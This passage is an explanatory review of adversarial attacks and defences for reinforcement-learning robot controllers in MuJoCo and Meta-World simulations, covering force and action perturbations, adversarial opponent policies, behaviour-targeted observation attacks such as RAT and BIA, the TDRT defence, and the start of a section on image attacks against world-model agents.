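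The largest permitted force plays the same role as the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Pinto and colleagues note that an unreasonably strong attacker can always stop the robot, and that very large forces make training unstable. The limit also matters because the largest disturbance is almost always the attacker's best choice in such a game, according to *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a study of simulated driving. That study therefore gives the attacker a second reward for weaker disturbances. The basic game is still used, for example in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026).

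MuJoCo lets a program apply any force to any body part at every step, even if nothing in the scene could produce it. In Gymnasium's version of Hopper, that would allow 125 precisely aimed pushes per second on a moving foot. A person can shove a robot or pull it with a rope, but can't push that often or that precisely. A learned force attacker is therefore better understood as a harsh stand-in for wind, rough ground and collisions than as a model of a human attacker.

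### Altered motor commands

An attacker can also change the policy's chosen action before it reaches the motors. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two versions of this attack. In both, the policy chooses the action $a$, the attacker chooses $\bar{a}$, and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the attacker's influence.

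- In the *probabilistic* model, the robot executes $\bar{a}$ instead of $a$ with probability $\alpha$.
- In the *noisy* model, the robot always executes the mixture $(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar{a}$.

The noisy model takes a weighted average of the policy's and the attacker's actions, although Tessler and colleagues describe it as adding a perturbation. With $\alpha = 0.1$, if the policy commands a torque of 1 and the attacker commands −1, the motor receives 0.8. The attacker can therefore shift a torque by at most 0.2 and cannot push it beyond the motor's range. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) treats this model and RARL as the same two-player game with different moves for the attacker.

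Tessler and colleagues relate the probabilistic model to sudden pushes and the noisy model to errors in the robot's mass. The comparison with pushes is loose, because the attacker takes over at random, independently at each step. A real shove lasts longer than 0.04 seconds, or five actions on Hopper at 0.008 seconds each, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ the attacker replaces five actions in a row only about once in a hundred full episodes.

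The two models also differ mathematically. In the probabilistic model, the value of a state under the best play on both sides is

$$v(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_{a}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,v(s')\big] + \alpha \min_{\bar{a}}\big[r(s,\bar{a}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,v(s')\big].$$

Because the policy's choice affects only the first term and the attacker's only the second, the policy can pick its best action without guessing the attacker's current move, and it doesn't need randomness. In the noisy model, the two choices mix before they reach the physics, so the best action can depend on what the attacker does. As in rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player may then do worse than a random one. Tessler and colleagues prove that the best policy in this model sometimes has to be random, although the policies they train for both models are deterministic.

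The experiments adapt DDPG, an algorithm that trains deterministic policies, by adding a network for the attacker. The researchers tested five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 on Hopper and chose 0.1 for both methods. Both then beat ordinary DDPG on most of the other MuJoCo tasks, with and without disturbances, which the researchers attribute to a regularising effect of the training. The probabilistic method did worse than ordinary DDPG on InvertedPendulum, perhaps because an attacker with that much influence prevents the policy from learning to balance the pole.

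The tests changed the robot's mass or replaced some actions with random ones. Neither is a learned attack, so the results are evidence of robustness to faults and modelling errors but not to the worst-case attacker in the definitions.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, test stronger attacks. Their attacker adds a shift $\delta$ of at most $\epsilon$ to each motor command. Instead of training a second network to attack, they train a critic that assumes the worst shift at every future step:

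$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(s')}\, Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a'+\delta)\Big].$$

WocaR-RL's critic does the same for false observations, but here the attacker can cause any action within $\epsilon$ of the chosen one, so the program doesn't have to estimate which actions are possible. The policy then maximises a weighted sum of the ordinary critic and $Q_{\text{adv}}$. When the two would change the policy in opposing directions, the program removes the conflicting part of each change.

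The table gives returns for TD3, for the better of Tessler and colleagues' two methods, and for Nie and colleagues' OA-TD3. "Attacked" means that the attacker picks the worst shift using a $Q_{\text{adv}}$ newly trained for each policy.

| Task | TD3 clean | TD3 attacked | 2019 method clean | 2019 method attacked | OA-TD3 clean | OA-TD3 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 | 719 | 705 | 56 | 6,228 | 2,853 |
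| HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 2,941 | 1,461 | 676 | 12,088 | 3,228 |
| Hopper | 3,155 | 621 | 2,865 | 806 | 3,618 | 914 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 740 | 2,616 | 1,070 | 4,725 | 1,172 |

As with false observations, random noise is a poor guide to the worst case. TD3 scored 3,925 on Walker2d under random shifts, almost the same as without an attack, but 740 under the strongest attack.

OA-TD3 has the highest score in every column pair, but the gain under attack is convincing only on Ant. On HalfCheetah, it leads TD3 by 287 points, but the reported uncertainty of each score is more than 400. On Hopper, it scores less than a robot that stands still for a full episode. The PPO-based version did much better on Hopper, scoring 2,575 under attack compared with 1,473 for ordinary PPO.

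The 2019 method's clean score of 705 on Ant is also below the score for standing still, which is hard to reconcile with the improvements that Tessler and colleagues reported. Part of the difference may be due to their baseline, DDPG, which is weaker than TD3, and some of the rest may be due to poor tuning in the newer comparison.

Nie and colleagues' strongest attack adapts to each defended policy, which is a strength of the test. But the attack's quality depends on an approximate critic, and their main comparison doesn't include an attacker trained by reinforcement learning over whole episodes, which might lower the scores further.

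Altering actions in MuJoCo only requires changing a few numbers before they reach the simulator. On a real robot, the attacker would need control over the link that carries the motor commands. Someone with that access would have little reason to stop at a shift of 10% to 30%, except to avoid detection. The test is more naturally read as a model of faults. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists noisy actuators, limited power and actuator failure as everyday causes of altered actions.

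### Disturbances that can't change suddenly

Most of these attackers may reverse a disturbance completely from one step to the next. Wind, a slope or a weakening battery doesn't behave like that. A more realistic threat model limits both the size of the disturbance $\delta_t$ and how fast it can change:

$$\|\delta_t\| \le \epsilon, \qquad \|\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}\| \le \bar{\epsilon}.$$

*Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) treats disturbances that are linked over time as a game between the policy and the attacker. To illustrate, suppose an attacker on Hopper may shift a torque by up to 0.2 in either direction but change the shift by only 0.02 per step. Going from −0.2 to +0.2 then takes 20 steps, or 0.16 seconds, which is a long time for a robot about to fall.

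The attacker's best move depends on the previous disturbance as well as the robot's state, so a learned attacker needs both as input. The restricted attacker can't do more damage than an unrestricted one with the same $\epsilon$, which can make all the same moves. A defence like OA-TD3, whose critic allows any shift at every step, is therefore too pessimistic here and may give up more performance than necessary.

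A policy trained against an unrestricted attacker may still handle a steady disturbance badly. Learned attackers are imperfect, and one that mostly uses rapid jolts never exposes the policy to a constant sideways force. It is easy in MuJoCo to test both with and without a limit on how fast the attack can change, since the limit takes only one more line of code. Of the limits on forces and motor commands, this one probably comes closest to the disturbances that nature, or a person with a rope, can produce.

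### Sweeps over mass and friction

Researchers can also test a policy without an attacker by changing the physics. They train it with the simulator's standard values, freeze it, change a parameter such as the torso's mass, and run a set of episodes. Repeating this for many masses gives a curve of average return against mass. Varying mass and friction together gives a grid of returns, which papers usually show as a heat map.

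Pinto and colleagues ran such sweeps around the standard torso masses, which are 3.53 kilograms for Hopper and Walker2d and 6.36 for HalfCheetah. The RARL policies performed better than the TRPO policies when either mass or friction changed. When both changed together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL scored higher for most combinations. On Hopper and Walker2d, the attackers had pushed only on the feet, so the gain carried over to a torso change that was absent from training. But TRPO is the only baseline, and a policy trained on randomly varied masses and frictions, a technique that already existed, would have been a more demanding comparison.

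Some tasks don't suit a sweep over mass. Swimmer barely reacts to a change in mass, so Pinto and colleagues left it out. Humanoid's observation includes the mass of each body part, so changing the mass also changes the policy's input, and a drop in return could come from either change.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) plots returns relative to the return at a mass of 1.0. Such a plot doesn't show which policy has the higher return, and neither does the percentage of return that a policy keeps under attack.

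Averaging over the grid can also hide a failure. Suppose a sweep has three masses and three frictions, so nine cells. Policy A scores 3,500 in eight of them and 300 in the ninth, where the robot is heavy and the floor slippery. Policy B scores 2,800 everywhere. A has the higher average, 3,144, but B has the better worst case by 2,500 points. Pinto and colleagues use a measure between the two, the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases:

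$$\rho_{\text{RC}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho \mid \rho \le \mathcal{Q}_\alpha(\rho)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the return for one setting of the physics and $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha(\rho)$ is the value below which the worst share $\alpha$ of the returns lies. For the worst third of the grid, A averages 2,433 and B still 2,800. RARL doesn't compute this measure during training. Instead, a larger force limit pushes the policy to prepare for rarer and worse cases.

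The choice between the average and the worst case depends on what the tester knows. The average treats all nine cells as equally likely, and widening the grid changes it even if the policy stays the same. The worst case can be found without probabilities, but a single impossible cell, such as a frictionless floor, can give every policy the same terrible score. Xu and colleagues describe a compromise called the *distributionally robust* approach. It looks for the worst result over a set of plausible probability distributions and usually leads to less cautious policies than optimizing for the worst case.

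A policy may also do worse than it did in the lowest-scoring cell of a sweep, either between two grid points or when the friction changes halfway through an episode. But random variation between episodes tends to make the lowest of many measured averages lower than the policy's true average in that cell, so the tester should run the cell again with new episodes.

MuJoCo's description of a robot includes its mass and friction, so it is easy to test a policy across a range of values for each. Newer suites such as Robust-Gymnasium include changes of this kind. A real attacker could cause similar changes by strapping a weight to a robot or pouring oil on the floor. However, these sweeps use values chosen in advance and don't search for the ones that hurt a particular policy, so they mainly test robustness to accidents and modelling errors.

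### A second robot as the attacker

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied an attacker that can only move its own body. They used four two-player MuJoCo games, with opponents trained in an earlier project. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

| Game | Rule | How the attacker played |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | a humanoid shoots a ball at a goal that another humanoid guards | as goalkeeper, never stood up |
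| You Shall Not Pass | a humanoid must run past another to a finish line | as blocker, never stood up |
| Sumo Humans | the humanoid still standing after the other falls wins | knelt in the centre of the ring |
| Sumo Ants | the same with four-legged robots | won far less often than in Sumo Humans |

The victims had trained by *self-play*, against older versions of their opponents, for 680 to 1,360 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an attacker against it with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. Training the attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores. As with SA-RL, the attacker had no access to the victim's parameters.

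In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It won by lying on the floor in odd positions, and the runner fell over without any contact. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues tested a "masked" runner, which always observed the blocker in a typical starting position. The table gives the share of games that the blocker won.

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
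|---|---|---|
| normal | 47% | 78% |
| attacker | 86% | 1% |

Seeing its opponent helps the runner against a normal blocker but hurts it badly against the attacker. The attacker therefore wins through what the runner observes, not by blocking its way. This is in effect an observation attack, although the runner's mistakes come from accurate readings of the opponent's body.

Unfamiliar behavior alone can't account for the attacker's success. Gleave and colleagues tested the victims against an opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in the sumo games, even though the random opponent also produced unusual activity inside the victims' networks. But in Kick and Defend, these two opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so part of the attacker's success there may be due to kickers who often miss.

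The sumo results are more mixed. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the kneeling attacker. Against two others, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best ordinary opponents did. The attacker also benefited from a rule change by Gleave and colleagues, which gave a loss instead of a tie to a player who fell before any contact.

They attribute the weak results in Sumo Ants to the attacker being able to influence fewer readings, 15 compared with 24 for the humanoids. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

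In You Shall Not Pass, training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's share of wins from 87% to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the attacker no longer played well against normal blockers. One that trained against both lost 57% of games to the normal blocker, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved runners, and the new attackers won at least as often as the original had. But they had to trip the runner to win, which is a more ordinary tactic.

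In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, a 2020 article on the same work, Gleave compares the set-up to traffic, where other drivers can affect what a car's camera sees but can't make a building disappear. This is one of the easiest attacks tested in MuJoCo to imagine outside a simulator, because the attacker needs only a body and no connection to the victim's electronics. Preparing the attack would be harder, because the simulated attacker trains for millions of steps against a frozen copy of the victim, and a real attacker would need a similar copy. The simulated victims also receive the exact positions of their opponent's joints, while a real robot would have to estimate them from cameras or other sensors.

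### Objects placed before the episode starts

An attacker can also change the agent's surroundings before an episode starts. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) limit the attacker to such changes, and only allow them if the resulting scene could arise in normal use. They tested this in Overcooked, a two-dimensional cooking game in which the agent has to make and serve soup, rather than in MuJoCo. In their view, the usual benchmarks don't explicitly include interaction between the agent and its environment.

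The attacker could make up to three changes, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. It used the policy's gradients to estimate how much each change would disturb the agent's usual actions, then combined the most disruptive ones. On one kitchen layout, an agent trained by self-play scored 399.5 in the normal kitchen. Random changes alone cut its score to 36.1, and the attacker's changes cut it to 5.0.

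RADIAL, a defence against false observations, scored 51.1 under the attack on the same layout. It had trained against shifts of at most 1/255 in each input number, so its failure against an unexpected onion is not surprising. Wang and Liu's own defence first teaches the agent to act in altered kitchens much as it did in the normal one, then continues reinforcement learning in both. It scored 196.3 under attack and 459.7 in the normal kitchen, better than the original agent.

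Anyone with access to a room can move objects in it, so rearranging objects takes less skill and equipment than most of the other attacks. The walking tasks contain only a robot and a floor, which leaves little to rearrange. Meta-World would suit the test better because it has a table and movable objects, but its standard 39-number observation leaves out any object that isn't part of the task. A policy that relies on this observation wouldn't detect an extra object on the table, and the object could affect it only by getting in the arm's way.

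## Why do attack studies use Meta-World?

Meta-World lets an attacker aim for a specific behaviour instead of a low return. For example, an attacker can try to make an arm that has learned to close a window open it. All 50 tasks share one observation format and one action format, and each has a yes-or-no test of success, so a researcher can count how often an attack produces the intended behaviour. In two studies that did this, the proposed attacks succeeded in 55% to 91% of episodes on average against undefended policies. Training a policy against return-lowering attackers gave it little protection on most tasks, while penalising its sensitivity to false readings worked better.

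### A goal other than a low return

A robot arm meant to close a window earns a low return if it misses the handle, hovers over the table or pulls the window open, so an attacker who only minimises the return has no reason to prefer opening the window. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2026), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, point out that negating the reward doesn't help either, because Meta-World has a separate and fairly complicated reward function for each task. A *behaviour-targeted attack* therefore needs a separate description of the behaviour the attacker wants.

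Meta-World's tasks provide ready-made target behaviors for an attack. Every task has 39 observed numbers and four action numbers, so a policy that opens windows can run in the same scene as a policy that closes them, and the researcher can compare their actions number by number. In the MuJoCo walking tasks, Walker2d's six torques can't be matched to Hopper's three, so an attacker can only target a different way of moving the same body.

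An attack can also raise a policy's return. Yamabe and colleagues left a Hopper policy half-trained, as a stand-in for a car whose maker limits its speed, and attacked it to make it go faster. Its return rose from 1,405 to 3,198, close to the 3,513 of the fast policy they wanted it to copy. A researcher who measures attacks only by lost return would record this one as an improvement.

Both studies of behaviour-targeted attacks use Meta-World tasks that come in opposing pairs: opening and closing a window, a drawer and a faucet, and locking and unlocking a door. Yamabe and colleagues add pressing and pulling a handle, which brings the total to ten of the 50 tasks. In all ten, the arm moves a part that slides or turns on a fixed mounting, so the results don't cover tasks that require carrying a loose object, such as pick and place.

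The starting scene is another complication. An arm that learned to close windows trained with the window initially open. Making it open a window is hardly meaningful unless the window starts closed, but the arm never trained on that scene and may be easier to mislead there. Neither study specifies which starting scene it used.

### RAT: an attack that learns from preferences

In *RAT* (2024, published at AAAI 2025), Bai, Liu and colleagues want to let an attacker specify a behaviour without writing a reward function or having a policy that already shows it. The attacker may shift every reading by up to $\epsilon = 0.1$ at each step and doesn't need the victim's reward. But RAT is a white-box attack because it computes gradients through the victim's network.

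RAT trains several networks together. The first step is to learn the attacker's goal from comparisons. A teacher looks at two 50-step stretches of behaviour, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and picks the better one. A reward model $\hat{r}$ learns to predict the choice:

$$P(\sigma^0 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat{r}(\sigma^0)}}{e^{\sum \hat{r}(\sigma^0)} + e^{\sum \hat{r}(\sigma^1)}}.$$

If the total predicted rewards of the two stretches differ by 1, the model gives the stretch with the higher total a 73% chance of being preferred. An *intention policy* $\pi_\theta$ then learns to maximise $\hat{r}$ by controlling the arm directly, without the victim.

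The adversary chooses the false observation $\hat{s}$ so that the victim $\pi$ acts as the intention policy would in the true state $s$. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[h(s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)\Big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical. The weight $h(s)$ comes from a further network, which learns to emphasise the states that matter most for the attack's success.

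A victim that has only learned to close windows may rarely reach the states in which a window opens. RAT therefore runs the attacked victim for the first part of each training episode and the intention policy for the rest, so that the training data include those states.

The "human" preferences in the experiments come from a program that always picks the stretch of behavior with the higher true reward for the attacker's goal, so the attacker receives the true reward function indirectly, through 1,000 to 9,000 error-free comparisons. Real people would make mistakes, and Bai and colleagues didn't test how much that would weaken the attack.

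Bai and colleagues attacked policies trained with SAC for one million steps on eight tasks. In one scenario, the attacker tried to make the arm go to a place far from its proper target, and succeeded if the arm ended within 5 centimetres of that place. In the other, the attacker tried to make the arm do the opposite of the victim's task. Bai and colleagues also adapted SA-RL and PA-AD, the learned attacks from the walking tasks, to maximise the reward for the attacker's goal. The table gives success rates averaged over the eight tasks.

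| Attack | Source of the attacker's reward | Wrong place | Opposite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAT | comparisons | 85% | 91% |
| SA-RL | true reward function | 63% | 24% |
| SA-RL | comparisons | 13% | 14% |
| PA-AD | true reward function | 1% | 23% |
| PA-AD | comparisons | 1% | 26% |
| Random noise | none | 0% | 1% |

RAT had the highest success rate in 14 of the 16 combinations of task and scenario, even though two of its rivals had the true reward. Its lead on opposite tasks is probably due in part to weak rivals. On the same eight goals, SA-RL with the true reward averaged 24% here but 49% in tests by Yamabe and colleagues, who searched over its learning rates. The victims and budgets also differed, so tuning may not explain the whole gap.

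The sample size is unclear too. Bai and colleagues report averages over 30 episodes, but rates such as 87.0% and 4.5% can't come from 30 yes-or-no outcomes.

Removing the intention policy hurt RAT the most, cutting success at opening a drawer in the wrong-place scenario from 99% to 22%. Removing the weights $h(s)$ lowered it only to 91%, and improved RAT's results on one of the four tasks tested.

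Bai and colleagues also used RAT as the attacker in adversarial training. On the faucet-closing task, a policy trained with RAT and WocaR-RL had an average return of 2,052 across three attacks, compared with 825 for ordinary ATLA. The gain on the door-locking task was much smaller (668 for ATLA with RAT and 545 without). In tests by Yamabe and colleagues, policies that solved their task had returns of roughly 4,000 or more, so most of these policies probably still failed under attack.

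### An attack that copies demonstrations

Yamabe and colleagues wanted an attack that works without the victim's parameters. The attacker observes the victim's inputs and actions in the *black-box* setting, and only its inputs in the *no-box* setting. The attacker specifies the goal with 20 recorded episodes of a policy that achieves it, instead of a reward function.

Their Behavior Imitation Attack (BIA) starts from the idea behind SA-RL: the frozen victim and the simulator together form an environment in which the attacker can learn. The missing piece is a reward that says how close the victim's behaviour is to the demonstrations. BIA gets it from a *discriminator* $D(s,a)$, a network that estimates the probability that a step came from the attacked victim and not from a demonstration. The attacker's reward for each step is

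$$\hat{r}(s,a) = -\log D(s,a).$$

The reward is about 0.1 when the discriminator gives a 90% probability that the step came from the victim, and about 2.3 when it gives a 90% probability that the step came from a demonstration. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the attacker, so the victim's behaviour under attack gradually becomes more like the demonstrations. Yamabe and colleagues prove that, with an ideal discriminator, maximising this kind of reward is the same as minimising the distance between the victim's behaviour under attack and the target behaviour.

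In the no-box version, the discriminator receives two successive states instead of a state and an action. This loses little information in Meta-World, because the physics is deterministic and the change in state shows most of what the arm did.

The table gives the share of 50 episodes in which an undefended victim achieved the attacker's goal. "One-step" is a white-box attack that adjusts each observation separately to make the victim's next action match the target policy's.

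| Attacker's goal | BIA, black-box | BIA, no-box | SA-RL, true reward | One-step | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close window | 72% | 74% | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| open window | 12% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 0% |
| close drawer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% | 22% |
| open drawer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| close faucet | 68% | 60% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| open faucet | 12% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| press handle | 100% | 100% | 98% | 16% | 2% |
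| pull handle | 100% | 100% | 92% | 6% | 0% |
| lock door | 50% | 42% | 46% | 4% | 0% |
| unlock door | 64% | 62% | 68% | 0% | 0% |

BIA and SA-RL both averaged 58%, so in this test the demonstrations were as useful as the true reward function. The one-step attack averaged 11% despite its access to the victim's parameters. As on the walking tasks, an attack that plans over the episode does far more damage than one that treats each step separately.

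The average combines very different results for different goals. No attack made the arm open a drawer, but random noise alone made it close one in 22% of episodes. An open drawer may be easy to push shut by accident. Yamabe and colleagues attribute the hard cases to a larger distance between the victim's usual behaviour and the target behaviour.

In these tests, a policy can also get a high return without completing the task. Under BIA, the victim averaged a return of 3,031 on the attacker's task of opening a faucet, two thirds of the target policy's return, but succeeded only 12% of the time. The arm was evidently collecting rewards for partial progress. Success rate is therefore the better measure for an attack of this kind.

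BIA needs few demonstrations. Four episodes worked about as well as 20, although one was too few to cover the varied starting positions. BIA needs more access than the term "no-box" suggests, because the attacker must run the victim many times and feed it false observations throughout. Training took about six hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

### What does a budget of 0.1 or 0.3 allow?

Most of the numbers in a Meta-World observation are positions in metres or orientations. As on the walking tasks, how far an attack can change them for a given $\epsilon$ depends on whether the researcher rescales them first.

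Bai and colleagues describe no rescaling. They add up to 0.1 to the state itself, so if their victims receive raw readings, the attacker can move every reported position by 10 centimetres along each axis. In a straight line, that is

$$\sqrt{3} \times 10\text{ cm} \approx 17\text{ cm}.$$

The attacker can also shift the hand one way and the object the other, which makes the observed distance between them wrong by up to 20 centimetres along each axis. The success thresholds on these tasks are 2 to 7 centimetres. Bai and colleagues call their perturbations "imperceptible", but even a 10-centimetre error is larger than any of these thresholds.

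The same budget has a different effect on orientations. A quaternion consists of four numbers whose squares add up to 1, and an unrotated object has the quaternion (1, 0, 0, 0). The attacker could report (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which corresponds to a rotation of about 22 degrees. The squares of these numbers add up to 0.84, so a simple check on the sensor data would expose the false reading, but the standard test doesn't include one.

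The observation also contains the previous step's readings. An attacker who controls a real robot's sensors could falsify each reading as it arrives, but would need access to the robot's memory to change it again one step later. The box of permitted observations lets an attacker change both steps' readings independently. The attacker can shift the object's reported position 10 centimetres to the left in the previous step and 10 centimetres to the right in the present one, and so fake a jump of 20 centimetres.

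The last three numbers are the goal position. If the attacker may falsify them, a sensible policy will carry out its task at the wrong place, and training cannot prevent this unless another reading reveals the true goal. RAT's success in its wrong-place scenario may therefore partly reflect how well the victim follows instructions. Neither study reports protecting the goal or the 14 placeholders that stay at zero when a task has only one object.

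Yamabe and colleagues do rescale. They standardise each reading with statistics from the victim's training, so their $\epsilon = 0.3$ allows a shift of 0.3 standard deviations. They don't publish the standard deviations, which rules out an exact conversion into centimetres. For illustration, if the hand's position along one axis had a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the attacker could misreport it by 3. To allow 10 centimetres, the standard deviation would have to be

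$$\frac{10\text{ cm}}{0.3} \approx 33\text{ cm},$$

which seems too much for an arm working on one small part of a table. The study with the larger $\epsilon$ thus probably gives its attacker less room. As with Humanoid's constant zeros, an attacker who works on the rescaled numbers can still move a placeholder input by 0.3.

### Defending without knowing the attacker's goal

A defender doesn't know in advance whether an attacker wants the window open or the faucet closed. ATLA trains a policy against an attacker that tries to lower the policy's return, so it prepares the policy only for that goal. Yamabe and colleagues therefore penalise the policy's sensitivity, as SA-Reg did earlier, because this method doesn't depend on the attacker's goal.

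They derive a bound on the attacker's gain $G$, which is the extra discounted reward that the best attack brings for the attacker's goal. With $\bar{R}$ as the largest reward per step, it has the form

$$G^2 \le \frac{2\bar{R}^2}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat{s}_t))\big].$$

The published version has $(1-\gamma)$ where this one has $(1-\gamma)^2$. The published result is too small for a total discounted reward, which is how the paper defines the gain, because the proof uses an average per step. The correction doesn't change the factor $\gamma^t$, which the defence depends on. A change in the policy's action early in the episode counts for more because it can affect everything that follows.

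Like the bounds for the walking tasks, this one is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 10, no attack can gain more than 1,000, and the bound is below 1,000 only if the divergence averages less than 0.005 per step. For a single motor, this requires false readings to shift the average command by less than a tenth of the policy's random variation.

Time-Discounted Robust Training (TDRT) multiplies SA-Reg's penalty at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$:

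$$\text{loss} = -J(\pi) + \lambda \max_{\hat{s}} \sum_t \gamma^t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat{s}_t)\big).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty falls to 37% of its initial strength after 100 steps and to less than 1% after 500. The policy can then react more sharply late in the episode, so it should lose less of its clean performance.

In the table, "attacked" is the attacker's highest average return across six attacks (lower is better for the defender), and "clean" is the victim's return on its own task without an attack. The victim in each row learned the opposite of the attacker's goal.

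| Attacker's goal | Undefended, attacked | ATLA, attacked | SA-Reg, attacked | TDRT, attacked | Undefended, clean | SA-Reg, clean | TDRT, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close window | 4,505 | 4,270 | 485 | 482 | 4,508 | 4,367 | 4,412 |
| open window | 566 | 586 | 272 | 254 | 4,543 | 4,092 | 4,383 |
| close drawer | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4 | 4,860 | 4,714 | 2,156 | 4,237 |
| open drawer | 1,556 | 1,158 | 403 | 378 | 4,868 | 4,161 | 4,802 |
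| close faucet | 3,409 | 4,108 | 1,559 | 1,789 | 4,544 | 4,304 | 4,740 |
| open faucet | 3,031 | 4,383 | 1,763 | 1,942 | 4,754 | 4,380 | 4,630 |
| press handle | 4,726 | 4,302 | 1,888 | 1,928 | 4,442 | 3,226 | 4,321 |
| pull handle | 4,268 | 532 | 10 | 7 | 4,546 | 4,094 | 4,468 |
| lock door | 2,043 | 1,020 | 478 | 487 | 4,690 | 2,299 | 2,769 |
| unlock door | 3,421 | 3,277 | 787 | 691 | 3,845 | 2,017 | 3,680 |

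In the slides for their conference talk, Yamabe and colleagues call adversarial training "ineffective" against these attacks, which fairly describes most of the results. ATLA policies were even easier to steer than undefended ones on both faucet goals. But ATLA cut the attacker's return by about half on locking a door and by almost 90% on pulling a handle.

The case for TDRT over SA-Reg rests on clean performance. TDRT's clean returns are higher in every row and 28% higher on average, though two rows account for most of that average and the median gain is about 13%. The largest gain, 97%, comes from the drawer-opening policy, where the attacker's return was as high with TDRT as without any defence. Yamabe and colleagues tried five penalty weights on that task, and TDRT failed at all of them. SA-Reg resisted the attack at weights of 0.2 and above but lost more than half of its clean return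 at those weights, so neither method produced a drawer-opening policy that was both capable and robust.

TDRT may also have failed on the handle-pressing goal. The table above uses Yamabe and colleagues' figure of 1,928 for the strongest attack, but their full results include an SA-RL attack that reached 4,067. If that figure is correct, TDRT did much worse than SA-Reg on this goal as well.

Part of the gain from both penalties may come from the placeholder inputs, whose weights stay near their random starting values in ordinary training. A penalty computed over every permitted false observation includes shifts in those inputs, so it should push their weights towards zero. Repeating the attacks with the placeholders protected would show how much of the gain remains.

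An attack's return is only a lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve. Yamabe and colleagues also trained the learned attacks against strongly defended policies, but observed that BIA's training can collapse when a victim is hard to steer. SA-RL, which receives the true reward, was often stronger in those cases.

They also report success rates only for undefended victims. This matters most for TDRT, whose penalty almost vanishes late in the episode. An attacker could let the arm close the window and then make it open the window again in the last 50 steps. Rewards are at most 10 per step, so this would add no more than 500 to the attacker's return. The defence would still look strong in the table, even though the window would end up open.

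## What do attacks on camera images show?

An attacker can falsify thousands of pixel values when an agent controls a robot from camera images. If the agent also has a *world model*, a learned predictor of what happens next, it carries information from each image into later steps, so one false image can disturb several actions. In tests from 2026, attacks that used the agent's own networks did far more damage than random noise. Cleaning up the images restored some of the lost performance, but less when the attacker took the clean-up into account. On simulated robots, attacks whose settings were found by automatic search did about twice as much damage as attacks with random settings, so testing with a fixed list of attacks probably overestimates how robust these agents are.

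### How a false image reaches later actions

The agents typically receive an image of 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That makes 12,288 numbers per time step, compared with 39 in the state-based attacks on Meta-World. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is easier to interpret for images than for states because every number is a brightness value. On a scale from 0 to 1, $\epsilon = 0.04$ lets the attacker change each value by up to about 10 of the usual 255 brightness steps.

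Most of the agents belong to the Dreamer family. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, describe the parts that these agents share. At each step, the agent computes

$$e_t = \text{enc}(o_t), \quad h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \quad z_t \sim q(\cdot \mid h_t, e_t), \quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, z_t).$$

The encoder turns the image $o_t$ into a shorter list of numbers, $e_t$. The memory $h_t$ depends only on the previous step, and $z_t$ combines this memory with the new image. Together, $h_t$ and $z_t$ form the *latent state*, the agent's summary of the situation, which the policy uses to choose the action.

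Another network predicts $z_t$ from the memory alone, so the agent can train on imagined sequences. In these sequences, the world model generates the latent states and rewards that would follow from the policy's actions. A critic estimates the return from each latent state, and the policy learns to choose actions that lead to high returns. After training, the policy acts without the critic.

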